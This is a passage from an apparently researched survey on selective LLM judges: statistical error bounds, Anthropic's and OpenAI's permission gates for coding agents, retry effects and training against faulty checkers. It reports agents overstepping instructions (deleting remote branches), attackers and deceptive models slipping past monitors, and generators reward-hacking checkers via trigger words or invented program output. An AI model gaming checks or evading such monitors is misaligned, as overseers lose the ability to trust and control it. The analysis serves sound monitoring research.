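*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) used fixed-sequence testing to decide when to trust a cheap judge. The judges chose the better of two responses, and a verdict was wrong if it differed from the human label. Where several people had labelled a pair, the label was their majority vote.

A method called simulated annotators estimates the judge's confidence. In each of five runs, the judge is given five examples of a different person's preferences, and the probability it assigns to each response is recorded. The results are then averaged, so confidence is low if the runs disagree. On one set of chat responses, this cut GPT-4's average calibration gap from 22 percentage points to 10. The gap was still only 11 points when the examples had random labels, so the improvement came mainly from averaging several runs, not from imitating particular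 people.

Mistral-7B judged each pair first, GPT-3.5 took the pairs on which Mistral was not confident, and GPT-4 took those on which GPT-3.5 was not confident. If GPT-4 was not confident either, the system gave no verdict. The researchers set each judge's threshold on the labelled pairs that earlier judges had left undecided. They divided $\delta$ equally among the three judges so the guarantee covered the whole sequence.

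The experiments used 500 labelled pairs and a $\delta$ of 0.1, with each test repeated on 1,000 random splits of the data. A valid method should therefore meet its target in at least about 90% of runs.

| Test and target | Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% agreement | GPT-4 judges every pair | 100% | 0% |
| | GPT-4, threshold set by observed error | 57.7% | 47.5% |
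| | Three judges, threshold set by upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chat responses, 85% agreement | GPT-4 judges every pair | 100% | 0% |
| | GPT-4, threshold set by observed error | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| | Three judges, threshold set by upper bound | 63.2% | 91.0% |

GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the accepted judgements on the chat responses, but the sequence with five simulated annotators still cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one simulated annotator, the sequence cost about two-thirds as much as asking GPT-4, and coverage fell only to 60.9%.

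Using weaker judges reduced coverage but not agreement. With a target of 80% agreement, a sequence of judges without GPT-4 decided 68% of the chat pairs at an eighth of GPT-4's cost, and 80.3% of its verdicts matched people's choices. GPT-4 alone matched them 77.8% of the time.

The undecided pairs were also harder for people. On average, 82% of annotators chose the majority answer on those pairs, compared with 90% on the pairs the judges decided. One person's answer may therefore not settle an undecided pair.

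### A guarantee on average

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a less strict bound and a measure of confidence that takes two runs of the judge instead of five. A judge may favour whichever response comes first, so SCOPE shows it each pair in both orders and averages the probabilities. If the judge gives response A a 95% chance of being better when A comes first but 35% when it comes second, the average is 65%, and the verdict counts as uncertain. With a 14B judge on MT-Bench, a test of chat responses, this measure separated right from wrong verdicts with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.60 for simulated annotators.

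For a target error rate $\alpha$, SCOPE chooses the threshold with the highest coverage that satisfies

$$\text{wrong verdicts} \le \alpha \times \text{accepted verdicts} - 1$$

With a 10% target, SCOPE allows up to 29 errors among 300 accepted verdicts, while the 95% upper bound would allow only 21. SCOPE allows more because it is designed to keep the error rate below 10% on average over all the labelled samples a team might have drawn. The stricter bound gives 95% confidence that the threshold chosen from the team's own sample meets the target.

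The table shows SCOPE's results with a 10% target, averaged over 1,000 random splits.

| Benchmark and judge | Error on all pairs | Error on accepted pairs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B | 26.2% | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| MT-Bench, Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 9.8% | 54.3% |
| RewardBench, Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3% | 9.9% | 59.4% |
| RewardBench, Llama 3.1 70B | 12.0% | 9.9% | 93.5% |
| Chatbot Arena, Qwen2.5-7B | 23.4% | 9.9% | 43.0% |
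| Chatbot Arena, Llama 3.1 70B | 19.0% | 9.9% | 58.3% |

The averages are so close to 10% that many of the individual splits probably exceeded it. A stricter target of 5% also reduced coverage on MT-Bench, to 1.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.2% for Llama 3.1 70B.

SCOPE's proof also has a weak step, which treats a new pair as interchangeable with the labelled pairs even after the procedure has used the labelled ones to choose the threshold. The procedure picks a threshold that looks good on those pairs, so results may be worse on new ones. Standard conformal risk control avoids this problem when loosening the threshold can only increase the loss. In SCOPE, loosening it can add either right or wrong verdicts, so the loss can go up or down. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) notes that the standard guarantee can fail arbitrarily badly in such cases.

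A large labelled sample limits how far the error can exceed the target. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that with $m$ candidate thresholds and $n$ labelled items, the excess is on the order of $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$, so four times as many labels would halve it. SCOPE's experiments used 1,000 labelled pairs, and average error stayed below the target, so the weakness may matter little at that size, though it could matter more with only 100 labels.

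### Searching for evidence before giving up

Both of those methods compare two responses. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies selective judgement to a critic that decides whether a single factual answer is right. If the critic is not confident, the system searches the web and runs the critic again with the top three results. If the critic is still not confident, the system leaves the answer for a person.

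The table shows the results when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers to 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. The researchers used half of each set to choose the thresholds.

| Target error | TriviaQA error | TriviaQA coverage | HotpotQA error | HotpotQA coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 8% | 63% | 5% | 4% |
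| 15% | 14% | 91% | 13% | 49% |
| 20% | 16% | 100% | 18% | 74% |

With a 20% target, the critic decided only 5% of the HotpotQA answers without a second step, 7% when it checked its own verdict, and 74% when it had search results. Most of the gain came from the different prompt used with the search results, although the paper attributes it to the evidence. With that prompt and an empty space in place of the search results, the critic still decided 57%.

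These results use no correction for trying many thresholds. The system has one threshold for each step and searches for the best pair. With 1,000 labelled answers, it may have up to a million pairs to try, so a Bonferroni correction is severe. With a 10% target, the correction cut coverage on TriviaQA from 63% to 1%. With a 20% target, it cut coverage from 100% to 93% on TriviaQA and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA.

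The correction is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same answers. Without it, average error still stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of generator, critic and question set. Those results are evidence that the uncorrected method works on these questions, but the proof covers only the corrected version.

### Which errors the bound counts

A bound on the rate of wrong verdicts does not limit a critic's miss rate. If 5% of outputs are faulty, a critic that confidently passes everything meets a 10% error target with full coverage but misses every fault.

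A team that wants to block outputs therefore needs separate bounds for passes and flags. To show that at most 1% of passed outputs are faulty, it needs to label about 300 passed outputs and find no faults. To show that the critic misses at most 1% of faulty outputs, it needs about 300 labelled faulty outputs, all of which the critic caught. If 5% of outputs are faulty, the team would have to label about 6,000 outputs to find that many.

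The bound may also limit errors as a share of all outputs instead of accepted verdicts. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) use this kind of bound in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, which combines several judges and counts an undecided pair as no error. If the bound is 10% and only 20% of pairs get an accepted verdict, half of those verdicts could be wrong.

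### What the guarantee assumes

An average error rate is a poor guide to how likely any single verdict is to be wrong. Suppose 1,000 of a critic's verdicts are accepted, 950 on ordinary code and 50 on security code. If the error rate is 0.5% on ordinary code and 10% on security code, the overall rate is just under 1%. The critic can therefore meet a 1% target while getting one in ten security verdicts wrong. A team that cares about security code needs a separate labelled sample of it to measure the error rate there.

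The guarantee also only limits how often the critic disagrees with the labels, which may themselves be wrong. If a bound allows 1% disagreement and the labels are wrong for 3% of the accepted outputs, up to 4% of the verdicts could be wrong. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the labels came from another language model, which compared each answer with a reference. When Badshah and colleagues instead required an exact match with the reference, a 14B critic's coverage on one question set fell from 56% to zero at a 15% error target. Exact matching marks many correct answers as wrong because they are worded differently, so the critic appeared to make more mistakes.

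New outputs must also resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested their method on responses from generators that were not in the labelled sample. It still met an 85% target in 91% of runs, though coverage fell from 63% to 55%. However, they divided the generators at random, so the new ones were not systematically stronger, and critics tend to miss more of a stronger generator's errors. Badshah and colleagues say any change to the task, generator or critic requires recalibration.

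Some changes may do little harm. The same researchers repeated their searches three months later and got substantially different web pages. The old thresholds still kept average error below every target they tried, with nearly the same coverage.

An adversary can break the guarantee by searching for wrong outputs that the critic passes with high confidence. A generator that retries after each rejection can have a similar effect even without an adversary, because its later attempts may not resemble the labelled sample. To cover retries, a team would have to calibrate on complete sequences of attempts, and it would still have no guarantee against a new attack.

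### When no useful threshold exists

If a critic is wrong too often, it must leave many outputs undecided however well it ranks them. Let $\mu$ be its error rate on all outputs, $\alpha$ the target and $p$ the coverage. At most $\alpha p$ of all outputs can have wrong accepted verdicts, and the undecided outputs can account for at most $1-p$ more errors. So $\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p)$, which gives

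$$1-p \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

A critic that is wrong on 20% of outputs must leave at least 11% undecided to meet a 10% target error rate on the rest, and at least 19% to meet a 1% target. Kotte shows that a system reaches this minimum only if it gives its wrong verdicts the lowest confidence. If confidence is unrelated to correctness and the error rate $\mu$ is above the target, the system can meet the target only by deciding nothing.

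Real critics can leave far more pairs undecided than the minimum. On MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on 26% of pairs, so it had to leave at least 18% undecided to meet a 10% error target. It left 75% undecided, mostly because its confidence scores were poor at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones. A better measure of confidence could let it decide many more pairs, which a better way of calculating the error bound could not do.

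Kotte tested these limits on models' own answers, using confidence scores instead of a critic's verdicts. The tests covered 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target error rate, with targets of up to 20%. The most successful of three bounds found a usable threshold in only 80 combinations. When models extracted data into a fixed format, their average error was 3%, and the system could use all the outputs. On one set of factual questions, their average error was 80%, and no threshold passed even with a 20% target.

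Thresholds usually failed when moved to a new dataset, with error exceeding the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. The models' error rates on the new datasets were between 40% and 84%, so at least a third of the outputs had to remain undecided to meet the target. A method that adjusted the threshold as results came in also failed in 14 of 16 cases.

A monitor that stopped giving answers whenever it could not confirm that the target was being met had no failures in the same 16 transfers. It needed labels showing whether each answer was right, including the answers it withheld. Kotte proves that a system with labels only for the answers it releases cannot keep the guarantee under every possible change, unless it releases nothing.

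## What happens when a critic blocks on its own?

Anthropic and OpenAI both let a critic block their coding agents' actions without asking a person. Both companies measured their critic's errors on test sets, but neither critic has a guaranteed error rate. When a critic wrongly blocks an action, the companies rely on the agent to find another way forward.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that people stop paying close attention after many of them. Auto mode, described in March 2026, replaces most of the requests with a critic's decision. It mainly targets what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user wanted. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches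 of code on a remote server.

An action goes through up to three steps.

1. An allowlist lets through tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, along with narrow exceptions that the user has set. Auto mode also allows edits to files inside the project, because people can review them later through version control.
2. A fast filter checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests. A language model answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
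3. If the filter flags the action, the same model reads the same material again, reasons about it and makes the final decision.

The reasoning step adds little computation overall because most actions never reach it. Its prompt also differs from the filter's only in the last instruction, so the system can reuse most of the earlier computation.

Anthropic published these error rates for the March version.

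| | False alarms, real traffic (10,000 actions) | Misses, real overeager actions (52) | Misses, synthetic attempts to leak data (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Like TinyV, the small answer checker, the reasoning step can overturn a flag but not a pass, so it can only remove false alarms and add misses. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 checked actions are dangerous. The filter alone would stop about nine of them and block 849 harmless actions. The filter and the reasoning step together would stop about eight and block 40 harmless ones. That is roughly 780 fewer false alarms for each additional miss. Still, about five in six of the remaining blocks would be wrong, because dangerous actions are rare in this example.

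In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the critic had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to overwriting the history of a shared branch. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but every change did more harm than good.

Choosing what to show the critic involved a similar trade-off. A critic that saw only the agent's commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested. Adding the user's messages solved that problem. Also adding the agent's messages and tool outputs made the critic worse at catching overeager actions.

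### How much the 17% can tell

A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means about nine misses. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, so the true rate could be half or nearly twice the published one. The increase from 6.6% to 17% is a difference of only five or six actions. Misses also rose in the larger synthetic test, from about 18 to 57 in 1,000, which supports the direction of the change.

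Anthropic also used the 52 actions to tune the fast filter and to choose what the critic sees, so the results may be better than they would be on new cases. The actions came from sessions in which an employee refused them or someone flagged them afterwards. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a critic to notice.

In a later test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the critic more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic never saw some of the attacks. Among these, the revised critic caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original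 had caught, so the improvement did not come only from fitting known examples.

These rates can't replace the 17%, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The announcement also gives no false-alarm rate for the revised gate, so it's unclear whether the improvement came with more false alarms. One customer, Gusto, had at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the gate is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were justified.

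Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an independent stress test in *Measuring the Permission Gate* and found that 81% of unsafe actions went through when requests were deliberately ambiguous. They do not consider this rate comparable with the 17% on ordinary work.

Auto mode now affects far more people than it did in March. Anthropic began making it the default in August 2026, after a study in which it stopped more dangerous commands than human testers did. By late November, terminal sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, and a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, had become the usual critic. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

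### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and its network access. The reviewing agent judges only requests to exceed those limits. In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues illustrated the results with 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
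| Denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Without the reviewing agent, all 720 requests would have interrupted a person. With it, only three did.

The team also ran the reviewer on requests that users had approved in March 2026, and it approved 99.1% of them. If all of those requests were safe, the false-alarm rate was 0.9%. But users often approve requests without understanding them, so some of the reviewer's denials may have been correct. The approval rate also doesn't measure how often the reviewer misses unsafe requests.

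The team used synthetic cases to measure misses because ordinary work at OpenAI contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as sending data to the wrong place or deleting something irreversibly. In attacks that planted instructions in material Codex read, it denied 99.3% of attempts to run outside code, reveal secrets or upload data. When the team added destructive deletions and data tampering, the share it denied fell to 90.2%. The team says most of the additional misses were actions the reviewer rated as not serious enough to block, and the team's researchers often agreed with those ratings.

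OpenAI's gate for Codex missed 9.7% of invented cases, while Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of real incidents. These rates don't show that OpenAI's gate is better, because the test cases were different, and auto mode missed only 5.7% of Anthropic's synthetic data leaks. Each company also tested its own product against its own idea of what a user would want stopped.

The two critics also receive different evidence. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads the agent's visible messages and tool outputs, but not its hidden reasoning. Auto mode's critic reads neither the messages nor the tool outputs. OpenAI's reviewer therefore has more information, but it also reads text that the agent or an attacker may have written to influence it.

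Trębacz and colleagues warn that the gate offers no guarantees. People and automated attackers both misled the reviewer into approving commands. The team also does not expect the gate to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary.

### What makes a false block tolerable

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% adds up over a long task. If an agent takes 100 harmless actions that need checking, and false alarms are independent, the critic has a 33% chance of blocking at least one. A critic that ended the session whenever it blocked an action would make long tasks impractical.

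Both gates instead return the denial to the agent with a reason. In auto mode, the reason is now usually the name of the rule the action broke, such as the rule against leaking data. Both systems also tell the agent not to seek the blocked result another way. After a denial at OpenAI, Codex found an acceptable solution in more than half of cases.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives two examples of an agent recovering from a block. Both used an experimental gate that shows the critic a report of a command's effects. In the first, a user asked the agent to deploy a project with a particular tool, which would also have overwritten a source file. After the block, the agent copied the project files itself. In the second, a database update would have deleted three tables. The agent instead backed up the database and ran only the part of the update the user needed. The user had requested the harmful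 command in both cases, so refusing alone would have left the work undone.

A gate can be less accurate if the agent can recover from a false block. The earlier example assigned a penalty of 1 to a review, 50 to a missed error and 5 to a wrongly blocked output, so blocking without review made sense only if more than 80% of flags were correct. Suppose instead that a false block has a penalty of 0.1 when the agent finds another way and 1 when it has to ask a person. If the agent recovers four times in seven, as in OpenAI's illustration, the average penalty for a false block is about 0.5. Blocking then has a lower expected penalty than a review at any probability of danger, and a lower one than letting the action run when that probability is above about 1%.

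In the example with 10 dangerous actions in 10,000, 17% of auto mode's blocks would be correct. Given the harm each kind of error does here, that is easily enough to justify blocking, though far too low for a gate that discards finished work. The reasoning step is justified on the same basis, because only about 0.1% of the actions it releases would be dangerous, and blocking them would do more harm than it prevented.

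If the critic keeps blocking the agent, a person has to step in. Auto mode and Codex both interrupt the agent after three denials in a row, and Codex also does so after ten denials in the last 50 reviews. If false alarms were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million sets of three. Three consecutive blocks therefore usually mean that the agent is persisting with something dangerous, or that the critic lacks a fact about the task and will keep making the same mistake. A person can settle either case. Anthropic says mistaken blocks are usually caused by missing information about the user's systems.

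The user can also overrule a block. In Codex, the user's approval covers one retry of the exact action that the reviewer denied. The reviewer still checks the retry and can deny it again if its policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

Some runs have no user to ask. In March, Anthropic ended such runs when they reached the limit on blocks. By late November, it let them continue past the limit without executing the blocked actions. This keeps false alarms from ending long automated jobs, but the limit no longer caps how many attempts an agent can make.

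### What retries do to the miss rate

When a generator can retry after a rejection, false alarms do less harm and misses do more. If a critic wrongly rejects 30% of correct answers, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject three correct answers in a row less than 3% of the time, so the generator loses a little time and then succeeds. But each faulty attempt is another chance for an error to get past the critic, as in the earlier example of five faulty submissions.

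If every attempt is wrong and the misses are independent, a critic with miss rate $m$ accepts at least one of $k$ attempts with probability

$$1-(1-m)^k$$

| Miss rate per attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 88% |
| 17% | 43% | 84% | 98% |

If a critic misses 10% of wrong answers and its misses are independent, an agent that submits ten wrong answers will get at least one accepted 65% of the time. That figure would be lower if the misses were correlated, and only 10% if the critic gave the same verdict on every attempt. For an agent that changes its approach after each refusal, the figure will probably be between 10% and 65%. Limiting the agent to three attempts helps much more than limiting it to 20.

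Real generators also produce right answers, and the critic may accept one of those first. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied how far retries can raise accuracy when the checker is imperfect. The earlier formula for faults in the passed pile gives the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and it doesn't depend on the number of attempts. If a weak model is right 20% of the time, and the critic misses 10% of wrong answers and rejects no right ones, 71% of accepted answers will be right, however many retries are allowed. A stronger model that is right 75% of the time would do better with one attempt and no critic.

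Stroebl and colleagues tested this on short programming problems. The usual unit tests for each problem served as the gate, and a much larger set of tests determined which programs were correct. The gate was an external check rather than a language model, but like a model critic, it passed some faulty programs, because its tests did not cover every case. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list. It wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the usual tests contained only whole numbers.

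The weaker a model was, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. For several models, even unlimited attempts could not match one attempt by GPT-4o. This is consistent with the finding that critics miss a larger share of a strong generator's errors, because weak generators make so many errors that more wrong answers can get through even at a lower miss rate.

Accepted answers also became less reliable as the number of attempts grew, which the formula does not predict. This happened because problems differ in difficulty. A model soon solves the easy ones and stops attempting them, so most later attempts are on problems it can't solve.

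An example with 100 problems shows the effect. The generator solves each of 50 problems 90% of the time and never solves the other 50. The critic has an independent 10% chance of missing each wrong answer and never rejects a right one.

| Attempts allowed | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 6 | 11% |
| 3 | 49 | 14 | 22% |
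| 10 | 49 | 33 | 40% |
| No limit | 49 | 51 | 51% |

Going from one attempt to ten adds about four right answers and 28 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the generator should stop after one attempt, even if further attempts are free.

In the experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number was at most five for all four models compared. When the harm was greater, the best number for some models was zero. With more attempts, reliability fell quickly for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. They also tested only programming problems, and wrong answers may pass more or less often in other tasks.

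This limit disappears with a proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof. The generator can retry as long as it has computing time, and occasional false alarms only slow it down. For an imperfect critic, Gupta and Joshi cite later theory in which the best achievable accuracy depends on the critic's performance at very strict cut-offs, where it accepts almost no wrong answers. Tests with only a few attempts per problem can't predict that accuracy.

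### Training a generator against a critic

A generator that retries after a critic rejects its answer may get a wrong answer accepted by luck. If it is also trained on the critic's scores, it can learn to produce that kind of wrong answer every time.

Whether this happens depends on the kind of error. Suppose first that the critic's errors are random, so that nothing in an answer makes a mistake more likely. A right answer gets a reward with probability $1-f$ and a wrong one with probability $m$. The difference is

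$$J = 1-m-f$$

If $J$ is positive, right answers get more reward on average than wrong ones, and the generator learns, but more slowly than it would with a perfect critic. If $J$ is zero, it learns nothing, and if $J$ is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. The language model verifier that missed 33.6% of wrong maths answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones has a $J$ of 0.50. If its errors were random, the learning signal would be about half as strong as with a perfect verifier.

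Experimental results are broadly consistent with this. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions. Its accuracy on competition maths still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. When the rewards were reversed for 50% of the questions, where $J$ is zero, the model did not learn.

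Random errors can be harmful. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, even though $J$ was still 0.4. With a fixed amount of training, a delay can also become a permanent loss. In one set of experiments, the losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points. Misses also do more damage than false alarms. In an experiment on code with $J$ at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most of the errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were misses, compared with 20.8 without errors.

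The larger danger comes from misses that the generator can learn to trigger. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such misses while training two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program with the correct answers assigned the rewards, and the researchers added one fault to it at a time. In one run, it accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", and in another, any answer that contained "python". Gupta and Joshi report the final accuracy.

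| Fault in the checker | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

The outcomes differ because each word led the model to work differently. With "Certainly", the model began its answer with that word, then mostly did the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote a short program it couldn't run and made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

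Learning stopped in both cases once nearly every answer contained the word. This training method compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If the checker accepts every answer to a question, all the rewards are equal, so they don't train the model to give right answers over wrong ones.

To predict which faults cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues calculated the same quantity with the true rewards and averaged it over the answers that contained the trigger. Suppose a model gives four answers to a question. Two are right, and the only one containing "python" is wrong. The average true reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so that answer scores $(0-0.5)/0.5 = -1$. Common triggers with a negative average tended to cause a collapse, because training rewarded a habit that produced wrong answers. Common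 triggers with a positive average usually caused a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative average tended to disappear before the model learned to use them.

The checker's miss rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of the model's final accuracy. In one run, the checker also accepted wrong answers that were slightly too high or too low. In another, it accepted slightly wrong answers in only one of those directions, so it made fewer mistakes at first. But final accuracy was worse in that second run, probably because training pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low. In both runs, the miss rate rose to nearly 100%.

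False alarms did much less harm, even in an extreme case. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums. As long as the checker accepts some correct answers, a generator can avoid whatever triggers false alarms and still be rewarded for being right.

These were small models doing arithmetic, and the researchers chose the faults. Gupta and Joshi found similar results with real language model judges. In one study, 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed after the model found wrong outputs that the judge accepted. But the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and none trained an agent against a checker that judges long, multi-step tasks.

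Systematic misses don't always lead to this outcome. In another study, incomplete unit tests rewarded wrong programs and raised the training score by about 8 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 training steps, which suggests the model never learned to exploit the gaps in the tests.

In the study with the five collapses, retraining the judge on the outputs that fooled it reduced the average number of wrongly accepted answers per run from 655 to 42 and prevented collapses from such errors. But when the researchers searched again, they found new outputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

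Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one for some of the training steps. When the generator would otherwise have stopped improving, using the perfect checker for one step in ten was enough to reduce the problem to a delay. Preventing a collapse required using it for every second step. Even then, the generator usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers, so the faulty checker still accepted almost everything. A team that looked only at the faulty checker's scores would therefore see near-perfect results whether the generator was improving or collapsing. To tell which was happening, the team would need to test samples of the generator's current answers with a reliable check throughout training.

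## How well do critics order a queue for checking?

Suppose a critic ranks 1,000 outputs, 100 of them faulty, and reviewers have time to read the 200 most suspect. They find 60 of the faulty outputs. Four measures describe how well the queue worked.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught at this review budget | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Precision among the items read | 60 of 200 | 30% |
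| Lift over random checking | 30% ÷ 10% | 3 |
| Share faulty among unread items | 40 of 800 | 5% |

A lift of 3 means reviewers found three times as many errors as they would have in 200 outputs picked at random. In general, if reviewers read a share $m$ of the outputs and catch a share $R$ of the errors, the lift is $R/m$.

Reviewers' time limits how many errors even a perfect ranking can catch, as in the earlier example with 500 errors and time for 300 readings. If half of all outputs are faulty and reviewers read 5% of the outputs, they can catch at most 10% of the errors, a lift of 2 over reading at random.

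*Auditing the Judge* measured this with a 5% checking budget. Three open models of 7B to 12B parameters solved maths problems and then judged their own answers. One ranking used the probability each model gave to "yes" when asked if its answer was right. The other used a probe, a small classifier trained on already marked answers to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. The third column below shows the most that a perfect ranking could catch.

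| Model and test | Answers wrong | Ceiling | Caught by the model's judgement | Caught by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6% | 82% | 26% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8% | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 18% | 28% | 12% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18% | 27% | 20% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27% | 19% | 16% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49% | 10% | 8% | 10% |

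The probe for Llama on MATH caught only 10% of the errors, but nearly every answer it selected was wrong, so it could hardly have caught more without selecting more answers. Gemma's probe on GSM8K caught almost half of the errors, but about 40% of the answers it selected were correct.

AUROC was again a poor guide to how well a critic works when only a few outputs can be checked. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the model's own judgement had a slightly higher AUROC than the probe, but the probe caught more errors in the top 5%.

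### Wrong answers about company accounts

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested similar rankings on a task closer to office work. Three models of 8B to 9B parameters had to calculate a figure, such as a growth rate, from an excerpt of a company's financial filing. The main test, FinQA, had about 6,100 questions for each model.

Wang compared several signals for ranking the answers. The simplest were the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. Another was self-critique, in which the model received the question and its answer in a new prompt and judged whether the answer was true or false. A small classifier combined all of these. A probe used the model's internal activations instead. The table shows the share of all wrong answers that reviewers would catch by reading the most suspect 10%, 20% or 30% of answers.

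| Model | Answers wrong | True-or-false judgement | Combined outputs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 22%, 37%, 50% | 22%, 38%, 51% | 27%, 45%, 58% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 18%, 32%, 44% | 21%, 38%, 53% | 26%, 44%, 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 21%, 36%, 48% | 22%, 38%, 51% | 22%, 38%, 51% |

At a 20% budget, the probe caught 7.5 percentage points more errors than self-critique for Qwen3 and 12 points more for Gemma-2. It had no real advantage for Llama, where it caught 38% of errors against 36% for self-critique, and the combined outputs did equally well.

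Ranking answers by the model's own judgement or by the probe is a useful but modest improvement on random checking. Out of 1,000 answers by Qwen3, about 301 would be wrong. Reviewers who read 200 at random would find about 60 errors. They would find 111 using the model's own judgement, 135 using the probe and 200 using a perfect ranking. With the probe, 166 errors would remain among the 800 unread answers, or about one in five.

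The overall figures also don't show that self-critique is poor at finding confident errors. Wang asked each model the same question eight more times and called an answer confident if all eight attempts agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of confident answers were wrong. When 20% of answers were checked, self-critique caught 23% of these errors for Qwen3, 22% for Gemma-2 and only 7% for Llama. Random checking would have caught 20%. Most of Llama's errors were in answers that weren't confident, so ranking by its own judgement put those answers ahead of the confident errors. The probe caught 40% of the confident errors for Qwen3, 33% for Gemma-2 and 26% for Llama.

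The probe's advantage was largest when a model had found the right figures but done the wrong calculation, or had reported a rise as a fall. It was smaller when the model had read the wrong line or year. The probe may partly be detecting how hard the question is, because a probe that used activations from before the model wrote its answer did almost as well on confident errors. In a smaller test, a probe on a network with random weights had an AUROC of 0.63, so surface features of the text also help to predict errors.

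A probe needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell use of a model usually don't give. It also needs marked answers to the same kind of question. When Wang trained a probe on FinQA and used it on a second set of financial questions, or vice versa, the AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and the probe usually did worse than the model's ordinary outputs. The probes in *Auditing the Judge* also transferred badly. Neither paper tested a separate, stronger critic that could read the working and check the calculation.

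### Ranking conference papers

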